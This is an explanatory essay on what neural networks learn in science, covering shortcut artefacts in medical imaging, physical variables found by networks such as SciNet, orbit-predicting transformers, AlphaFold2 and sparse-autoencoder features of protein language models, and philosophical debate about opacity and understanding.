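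Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the NIH, so a network could do well by identifying where an X-ray came from. A network could identify the institution more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and predicting pneumonia from the institution alone could give an AUC of 0.86.

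Part of the signal came from the small metal markers that radiographers place in the picture to show left and right. These markers differed between hospitals. This feature passes Buckner's first stage at the two original institutions and fails it elsewhere. It was an artefact of how staff took the pictures and was easy to understand once the researchers looked for it. The network's accuracy on the original hospitals' X-rays would not have revealed the problem.

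### Sex in photographs of the retina

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is a more promising case. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age to within about three years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had examined such photographs for more than a century without knowing that a patient's sex could be predicted from them.

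Poplin and colleagues tested the networks on two separate groups of patients, one from Britain and one from the United States, and got similar results for sex in both. This makes it unlikely that the networks were relying on the camera or clinic. The team also mapped the areas of the image that most affected the output. For sex, the maps highlighted the blood vessels, the macula at the centre of the retina and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These maps show where a signal is but not what it consists of.

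Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on British photographs and tested it on patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It identified the patient's sex correctly for 85 per cent of healthy eyes, but only 69 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the shape or appearance of the fovea.

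Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used maps from a network to form hypotheses, then tested them by measuring different photographs. They found that the area around the optic disc is darker on average in men, and that men's retinal vessels have more branches and a greater total length. Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex of Individuals*, combined measurements such as the colour of the retina and the angles of its vessels in a simple formula that identified a person's sex correctly about 78 per cent of the time.

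The signal therefore seems to be a real pattern in the eye. In Buckner's second stage, it has begun to move from the patterns people cannot understand to those they can, since doctors can now name and measure some of its parts. It was opaque because it was unfamiliar, and perhaps partly because it combines many slight differences that together predict far better than any one of them. The known differences still predict sex less accurately than the network does, and nobody has fully explained why men's and women's retinas differ in these ways.

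### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images in which radiologists can see no sign of it. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

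The researchers looked for an indirect way the networks might be predicting race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, while the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. Hiding differences in bone density by limiting the brightness of the X-rays had little effect. No single part of the body accounted for the result. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes until the picture no longer looked like an X-ray, the networks still did much better than chance.

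These controls rule out several simple explanations, but they do not show that the networks found a biological mark of race. Self-reported race is a social category connected with where people live, which hospitals treat them and how staff take their X-rays. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, traced part of the signal to technical settings. Digitally changing an X-ray's contrast or zoom changed a network's prediction of race, and some of these settings differed between racial groups in the original hospital records.

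At least part of the signal is therefore an artefact in Buckner's sense. Lotter expected many other factors to contribute, and it is not yet clear how much of the rest comes from patients' bodies. Tracing part of the signal was still useful. Networks trained to find disease had missed it more often in some groups of patients, and Lotter narrowed this gap by adjusting for the technical differences, without giving the networks any information about race.

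Gichoya and colleagues worried that, until someone traces such a signal, a diagnostic network could use race to give worse diagnoses for Black patients, and a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way of noticing. Doctors also often prescribe medicines without knowing how they work, but they can see whether a patient gets better.

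## Physical variables found by neural networks

Physicists know which quantities govern the motion of a pendulum or a planet. They can train a network on that motion without giving it those quantities, then look for them in its internal representations. This kind of check is harder for a network that distinguishes men's retinas from women's, because nobody has a full list of the features that differ.

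### Two numbers for a pendulum

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers. The decoder uses only those numbers to answer a question, such as where an object will be at a later time. The researchers trained SciNet on observations, questions and correct answers, but never specified what the few numbers should represent. If an object moves at a steady speed v from a starting point x₀, for example, the encoder needs to pass on only x₀ and v, because the object's position at any later time t is x₀ + vt.

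One test used simulated pendulums that gradually slow down. Their motion follows the equation

acceleration = −(k/m)x − (b/m)v,

where x is the distance from the middle, v the speed and m the mass. The spring constant k sets how strongly the pendulum is pulled back, and the damping constant b sets how quickly it loses speed. The philosopher Florian Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the result. SciNet's bottleneck had room for three numbers. After training, one of them tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third hardly responded at all.

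SciNet separated the two constants partly because Iten and colleagues trained it to keep the numbers in the bottleneck statistically independent. They reasoned that physicists can usually vary one physical parameter without changing the others, and their simulated data met this assumption. If strongly damped pendulums had always had stiff springs too, SciNet might have used a single number for both constants.

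SciNet also worked for quantum systems. The researchers gave it the results of some measurements on a qubit, the simplest quantum system, and trained it to predict the results of others. Its errors stopped falling once the bottleneck held two numbers for one qubit, or six for a pair, which is as many as quantum theory needs to describe these states. When the measurements left out part of the information about the state, the errors stayed high however wide the bottleneck was. A network can therefore indicate how many unknowns a system has, and whether an experiment captures them all, before anyone has a theory of the system.

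### Mars as seen from the Sun

In another test, Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations from Earth of the Sun and Mars, covering the lifetime of Nicolaus Copernicus, who argued in the sixteenth century that the planets go round the Sun. This time they required each number in the bottleneck to change by the same amount every week.

Angles measured from the Sun meet this requirement, but angles measured from the Earth do not, because Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. On the circular orbits that the researchers assumed, the Earth advances around the Sun by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. SciNet received only angles measured from the Earth, but its two numbers were combinations of the angles measured from the Sun.

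This result depended heavily on the researchers' decision to require steady change. They acknowledge that people have to choose what makes a representation good. SciNet also stored mixtures of the two angles rather than the angles themselves. The sum of the angles grows by about 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by about 3.2, so a network that stores the sum and difference predicts just as well as one that stores the angles.

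### Variables taken from video

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) started from video rather than from measurements that physicists had already chosen, such as the positions and angles used by SciNet. One frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and how fast it is changing, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum.

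The researchers first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two. Its bottleneck was much smaller than the images but still much larger than necessary. They treated the contents of the bottleneck at each moment as a point in space and examined how the points were spread out. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours found. On a surface, the number roughly quadruples, and with d independent variables it grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ. The researchers used this relationship to estimate d, then trained a second network to compress the bottleneck's contents into d numbers, which they called *neural state variables*.

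A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four variables: the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle changes. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the program's estimate was 4.7. Because positions and speeds come in pairs, Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, which gave the correct answer of 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5. Someone studying an unfamiliar system might not know that its variables come in pairs, so the method relies partly on existing physics.

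The team also filmed systems for which nobody knows the right number of variables. The program found 8 for a lava lamp, 8 for an air dancer (the fan-blown fabric tube often seen outside car dealerships) and 24 for flames in a fireplace. Chen and colleagues could say only that the order of these numbers seemed reasonable. The 24 variables presumably describe the flickering on the screen better than the fire itself, since a small video leaves out most of what the burning gas is doing.

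### Why the variables were hard to recognise

Two of the program's four variables for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, told Columbia Engineering that "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking".

Chen and colleagues trained a small network to translate all four variables together into the familiar ones, using correct values for 30 per cent of the data. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, compared with 29 and 46 degrees when the four variables came from a standard linear method. It was much less accurate for speeds, with errors of around 90 and 130 degrees per second. The familiar quantities were therefore at least partly present, but spread across several numbers.

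This is to be expected, because many sets of variables can describe the same system equally well. Take a pendulum that makes only small swings. With time in suitable units, its angle θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −θ. Now define two new variables:

u = θ + ω and w = θ − ω.

The variables u and w keep all the information in θ and ω, because θ is half of u + w and ω is half of u − w. The new laws are that u changes at the rate −w and w changes at the rate u, which is exactly as simple as the old laws. Another pair, such as θ and ω + θ³, would also allow perfect predictions, but its laws would be longer.

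The new variables only have to give every state of the system its own set of values. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair for the pendulum, but these do not quite meet the condition, because a pendulum has the same two energies at a given height on either side of its swing, whichever way it is moving.

Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but a different set. Someone who used u and w would make the same predictions as someone who used θ and ω, and either could translate into the other's terms. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, went beyond this result when he wondered whether intelligent aliens might have discovered different laws of physics, as did Columbia Engineering when it took the result as evidence of alternative ways to describe the universe.

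Physicists have good reason to prefer angles, because angles also apply to doors, wheels and planets. The program's variables described only one pendulum in front of one camera, but they were useful there. When the researchers made long forecasts by feeding each prediction back into the program, the networks with large bottlenecks soon produced blurred or empty pictures, while the version with four variables kept producing recognisable pendulums. But a concept should also work in new settings, and the experiment did not test whether these variables would.

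### A network that predicted orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reuse directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Like the Babylonian tables, the transformer predicted positions extremely well without anyone giving it a law of gravity.

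Johannes Kepler had also predicted the planets' positions accurately, by showing that their orbits are ellipses. Newton used forces to explain the ellipses and much else, including tides and falling stones. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had made the same step from orbits to forces.

Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. The examples never determine how to treat new cases, so the network's outputs for those cases reveal which similarities it relies on. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines everything that happens next. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depend only on this state. For each one, they trained a copy of the transformer a little further on 100 examples and recorded its outputs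 for other orbits. If the transformer had relied on the Newtonian state, its outputs would have been similar for orbits in similar states each time. Instead, they were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

The researchers then trained the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 simulated pairs of bodies. They summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits the data. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Symbolic regression on five samples of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas, none of which matched Newton's law.

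| Sample | Formula to which the force was proportional |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance altogether. The five formulas differ because the transformer's predictions followed no simple law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so they should not be read as five theories of gravity. As a check, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a basic statistical method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law all five times. So the search works, although this method had an easier task than the transformer, which had only positions.

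The task was also physically hard because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Its mass can therefore hardly be inferred from its positions, and the force can't be calculated without the mass. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

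Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep enough information for their original task and lose some of the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves, and more than 99 per cent of the moves they predicted were legal. The researchers then trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board. It often produced the wrong board, but one that allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

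### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the transformer's design. They made three changes, none of which gave the network information about gravity.

The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no indication that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained transformer's representations of these words, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions so imprecisely can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

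This caused small errors to build up from one prediction to the next, until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect information. After that, its forecasts were better than those of the networks that used intervals.

The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. With 100 past positions, it could predict by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. Newton's laws need only two. If the positions are a short time Δt apart,

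next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Suppose a planet's coordinate was 10 and is now 12. Without gravity, it would next be 14. If gravity contributes −1, it will be 13. Training a network to predict the next position from only two positions therefore strongly favors computing the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

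Liu and colleagues looked for both sets of concepts with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers matches a chosen quantity. For the ellipse, these quantities included its length and width.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network with the longer memory represented Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly, and the one with the shorter memory did the same for Newton's forces. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. A researcher who kept only the more accurate network would therefore have discarded the one that represented Newton's forces.

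It is less certain that the second network had acquired Newton's concept in full. All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the network never had to account for different masses. A linear probe can find only what researchers already know to look for, and it does not test, as Vafa and colleagues had tried to, whether the network can use the forces for anything else. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that represents forces would do better in situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation. It is plausible, because a passing star would pull a planet off its ellipse while the law of force would still hold.

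### Masses that nobody supplied

Particle physicists use concepts that are much further from direct observation than an angle or an orbit. Most of the particles they want to study decay too quickly to reach a detector, which records only the lighter particles they leave behind. If a particle decays into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, physicists can reconstruct its mass m from

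m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. For example, if two very light particles fly off in opposite directions with an energy of 62.5 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) each, their momenta cancel and m is 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. If they fly off at right angles, m is only about 88 GeV.

In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested whether networks need such formulas. They simulated 11 million collisions. Some produced a hypothetical heavy relative of the Higgs boson, and the others produced top quarks, which leave the same kinds of particles behind. The researchers trained shallow networks, with one internal layer, and deep networks, with several, to tell the two kinds of collision apart. The networks were given 21 basic measurements (mostly of momentum), reconstructed masses, or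 both. The table gives their AUC, the accuracy measure also used for the X-ray networks.

| Information supplied | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measurements | 0.733 | 0.880 |
| Reconstructed masses | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.816 | 0.885 |

The shallow network did better with the physicists' masses than with the basic measurements. Adding the masses to the measurements hardly improved the deep network, which suggests that it had already learned most of the useful information in the masses from the measurements. It did considerably worse with the masses alone, so the measurements must also have contained useful information that the masses left out. In a sample with 100 collisions of interest and about 1,000 others, the shallow network with both the masses and the measurements would produce a result of 3.7 standard deviations, and the deep network one of 5.0, the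 level at which particle physicists customarily announce a discovery.

These scores do not prove that the deep network used anything like mass. Boge finds stronger evidence in a 2018 study by the physicist Spencer Chang and colleagues, who removed the information about mass from their data. They weighted the collisions so that every value of the mass had the same total weight. For example, if 500 collisions give a mass near that of a new particle and 50 give some other mass, each of the 500 counts for 1/500 and each of the 50 for 1/50. The peak that marks the particle then disappears. In one simulation, this left their network doing no better than guessing. In another, the network did that badly only after they also removed information about the angles at which the particles flew out. The network had evidently depended on both quantities, although nobody had supplied either of them.

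### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge doubts that these networks have concepts, and proposes that they develop *functional concept proxies*, which play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. The network that Chang and colleagues studied could use mass to sort collisions, but it had no concept of a particle, or of particles colliding, to connect with mass.

Removing certain units from a network that generates pictures made trees disappear from its pictures, so those units functioned as a concept of trees. In a separate network, which generated pictures of bedrooms, some units added greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect it with smudges, and that the network had merely learned which pixels tend to occur together.

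The transformer trained on orbits, which Vafa and colleagues studied after Boge's paper appeared, fits this description well. What it used to predict positions was of little use for predicting forces. But the boundary between proxies and concepts is not sharp. Ritz's spectral terms were useful only for spectra, yet they were already a kind of concept before Bohr identified them with energies.

### Clever Hans and his opposite

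Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until an investigator found that it was responding to slight, unintended cues from its trainer. Computer scientists use the name for networks that succeed by relying on something irrelevant, such as an artefact of how hospitals take X-rays. Boge describes the opposite case, the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, in which a network succeeds by picking up features that hold across a great deal of data and matter to the science. Because no human has the concepts to recognise these features, scientists can predict results without understanding them.

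SciNet does not show how scientists would get out of this situation. Boge points out that physicists could easily find the pendulum's constants in the bottleneck only because they knew what to compare it with. Iten and colleagues hope that their method will suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics, but accept that extracting insight from an unfamiliar representation is still difficult. The double pendulum's two unidentified variables are a small example of this difficulty, even though physicists have understood the system for centuries.

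Physics has not yet produced a clear case of an Actually Smart Hans. The best candidate is the information that Baldi and colleagues' deep network found in the basic measurements but that was missing from the masses. It might be a quantity that physicists have not thought of, or many slight patterns with no simple description. Some of it could even come from the simulation, since particle physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, which can contain patterns that real ones lack.

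It is easy to mistake a network that relies on an incidental feature of its data for one that has learned the relevant physics. Boge and de Regt's *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* discusses networks that search for new phenomena by learning to compress and rebuild images of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. A network trained on ordinary jets rebuilt jets from top quarks badly, so it seemed able to detect a kind of particle it had never encountered. But when other researchers trained a network on top-quark jets, it did worse than chance at picking out the ordinary ones. Top-quark jets make more complicated images, and the first network had probably just been better at rebuilding simple images.

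The opacity in Boge's problem comes from unfamiliarity, because people do not have the missing concepts *yet*. Boge thinks the problem may arise but does not have to, and expects it to be hard to overcome if a network uses many new concepts at once.

High accuracy on the original task would not show whether a network had found something reusable. All three systems predicted accurately, but SciNet found familiar constants, the networks in the video experiments found an unfamiliar but workable set of variables, and the first orbit transformer learned nothing that carried over to forces. Researchers could tell these cases apart largely because they already knew the physics. When they don't, they can still give a network new tasks and check its answers by experiment. This would at least show whether it has found something reusable, even if no one can yet say what it is.

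## Protein structures predicted without known folding rules

Proteins carry out most of the chemistry in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, and usually has to fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to work. Genes specify only the order of the amino acids, called the sequence. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had done this for about 100,000 proteins, a tiny fraction of the billions whose sequences they knew.

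Researchers had been trying to predict protein shapes from amino acid sequences for about fifty years when AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, largely succeeded in 2020. Nobody had given it a set of folding rules, and it did not produce one.

### Why physics was not enough

Physicists know the forces that fold a protein. Opposite charges attract, for example, and oily amino acids tend to gather in the middle, away from the surrounding water. In principle, a computer could try every shape the chain might take and choose the one with the lowest energy. But if each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁸ years. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they cannot fold by going through every shape.

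The alternative is to simulate the chain's motion. Each step typically covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes 500 billion steps. Small errors in the simulated forces also matter, because a folded protein is usually only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, add that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings and that simulation had proved difficult even for proteins of moderate size.

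*Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010, researchers had begun looking to evolution for help. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose that two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two repel each other, so natural selection tends to favour descendants in which the other charge has reversed too. The table shows an invented example.

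| Species | Charge at position 12 | Charge at position 47 | Charge at position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | + |
| D | − | + | − |

Positions 12 and 47 always change together, which suggests that they touch even though they are 35 places apart in the chain. Position 80 changes independently of both. The pattern could arise by chance in only four species, so researchers compare many more sequences.

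### What AlphaFold2 computes

AlphaFold2 takes a protein's sequence and an alignment, which puts the sequences of related proteins in rows so that corresponding amino acids are in the same column. It can also use the known structures of a few similar proteins. It turns these inputs into two tables of numbers, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the second table has 40,000 entries.

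The first part of the network, the Evoformer, updates both tables 48 times, and each table affects the other. The distances between any three amino acids have to form a possible triangle. If A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 6 ångströms apart, then A and C can be at most 11 ångströms apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C partly from the entries for A and B and for B and C.

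The second part converts the tables into the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid's section of the backbone as a separate rigid triangle, and all the triangles start at the same point. The network then moves and rotates them step by step. It can temporarily separate neighbours in the chain, which makes it easier to adjust the whole protein at once. The network feeds the result back in and repeats the calculation. It also estimates the accuracy of its prediction for each amino acid.

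Jumper and colleagues trained the network on experimental structures released by April 2018. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and trained a new network on a mixture of experimental structures and the more confident predictions. AlphaFold2 places hydrogen bonds well, although it has no formula for scoring them. A conventional physics program tidies up the final structure without making it more accurate.

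### The 2020 contest

The standard test of such programs is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, with the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein left out. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. When Jumper and colleagues included all the atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms respectively. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough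 in protein structure prediction* (2021).

AlphaFold2 also did well outside the contest. On 3,144 newly published protein chains without a close match in its training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. Its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins.

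### Structure prediction in 2026

The original problem is now nearly solved for single domains, the compact parts of a protein that fold as units. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that predictors identified the overall fold of every domain in the 2024 contest.

Other problems are harder. CASP (2026) noted signs of a plateau in the 2024 results and designed the 2026 contest around the remaining weaknesses. One was predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which the organisers called a major failure area. Another was RNA, for which neural networks were usually no better than older methods, and both kinds of method did badly when no similar structure was known. A further difficulty is that many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved"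 structure prediction, but he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many such problems remained.

Some of these gaps are narrowing. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in California, released ESMFold2, which outperforms AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 system, at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that Biohub used the model to predict 1.1 billion structures. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well it would work on proteins very unlike those already known, since the first ESMFold was not especially good at them.

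The latest contest ended with a conference in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program generates candidate structures with several prediction engines and selects the best. Its predictions for immune complexes beat its rivals' but could still differ substantially from the experimental structures.

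### What biologists gained and what they still lack

Experimenters were among the first to benefit from the predictions. X-ray crystallographers measure how a crystal scatters X-rays, but these measurements lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. A nearly correct predicted shape can substitute for the missing information, and the crystallographers can then check the finished structure against their measurements. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* of Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI now offers more than 260 million free predictions. Researchers have used them in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops.

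In one well-documented example from drug research, Biohub researchers used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that would bind tightly to chosen targets. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports success against five targets involved in cancer and immune disease. One was CTLA-4, a protein that restrains immune cells and that some existing cancer drugs block. In laboratory tests, a high proportion of the designs worked as predicted. A protein that binds its target is still a long way from being a medicine, but finding one is a necessary early step.

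AlphaFold did not provide biologists with an explicit account of how a protein's sequence determines its shape. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said in January 2020 that the first AlphaFold had improved prediction but had not directly increased understanding of how sequence relates to structure. This is still broadly true of AlphaFold2. A biologist can see from a predicted structure which amino acids touch, but not why the chain folded that way rather than another.

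AlphaFold2 relies heavily on evidence that plays no part in folding. Amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve, and the network uses this pattern across related proteins to predict which ones touch. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote the structural biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma, who give haemoglobin as an example. AlphaFold accurately predicts the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never have that shape without haem, the iron-containing molecule it holds. AlphaFold receives no information about haem, but it was trained on structures of proteins that contained it.

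Buijsman and Durán also quote Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues, who argue that AlphaFold2 succeeded because biologists had already found nearly all the shapes that single domains take. On this view, the network mostly has to match a new sequence to a familiar shape. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 was also highly accurate on new folds. But it suggests why proteins unlike those in the training data remain a concern.

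Jumper and colleagues converted AlphaFold2's internal numbers into a structure after each of the Evoformer's 48 updates. The calculation runs four times, so this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the final structure within the first few updates. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the parts through almost the whole calculation. The intermediate structures need not match the stages of real folding, because the network learned only from finished structures.

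### Biological concepts inside the models

ESMFold2 is built on a protein language model, a network that learns from the sequences of billions of proteins. Such models usually learn by filling in hidden amino acids. Their internal numbers are hard to interpret because each can respond to several unrelated things, as in the superposition that Gorton and Lewis studied in image networks.

Researchers try to separate these things with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network. If x is the list of numbers inside the language model, the autoencoder computes

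h = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dh + c,

where E and D are tables of adjustable weights, b and c are lists of constants, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most of the entries in h at zero. Each entry in h is then a feature that is active only occasionally, which makes it easier to see what its active cases have in common. For example, if one number in x responds both to places that bind zinc and to places inside a cell membrane, h may have a separate feature for each. Biohub's autoencoder turns 2,560 numbers for each amino acid into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active at a time.

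Many of the features match known biology, although nobody labelled any of it during training. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer of an earlier model, ESM-2, and matched them with up to 143 known concepts, such as binding sites. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 combines general features with others specific to one family of proteins. In Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, features matched exons, the parts of a gene's message that a cell keeps, and introns, the parts it cuts out. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes these results.

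Different models also seem to learn similar features. In *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, Steenwyk compared ESM-2 with ESM-3, which learned from structures as well as sequences, and found that 78 per cent of the features matched, against 14 per cent expected by chance. By Buckner's standard, this is evidence that the features are not artefacts of one design, although the two models are closely related. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adjusting features in the language model underlying the first ESMFold changed the structures ESMFold predicted. *PairSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to tables of amino-acid pairs like those in AlphaFold2.

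Laboratory experiments support these models' predictions more directly than they support the names researchers give the models' features. Biohub's designed proteins bound their targets, so ESMFold2 must capture something real about how proteins fit together. But the experiments did not test whether a feature described as a binding site corresponds to binding sites.

The descriptions may also hide unknown concepts. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, described all 16,384 of Biohub's features, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 for catalysis. Existing biology probably doesn't have words for all of these features. A feature that tracked something unknown might match nothing in Simon and Zou's list of concepts, but an automatic system that has to describe every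 feature might give it a familiar and misleading name. These methods are therefore better at showing that a model has learned known biology than at revealing concepts that biologists lack.

### Sullivan on evidence and opacity

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when a model doesn't help us understand a phenomenon, the problem is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

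Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to a nearby empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board soon becomes segregated, even though no coin needs a majority of similar neighbours. Someone can use the model to understand segregation without following every coin or knowing how a computer version works, but they need evidence that real people move for similar reasons, because otherwise the model shows only how segregation could arise.

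Sullivan then compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It may rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order, and researchers know much less about how its patterns relate to the causes of disease. Sullivan concludes that the networks differ in how much understanding they provide because of the evidence linking their patterns to disease, rather than their opacity.

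AlphaFold2 supports part of this argument. There is excellent evidence that its predictions match real protein shapes, and biologists can use those shapes to understand what proteins do. For example, if two parts of an enzyme form a pocket that fits a particular molecule, a biologist can explain why the enzyme acts on that molecule, without knowing anything about AlphaFold2's weights.

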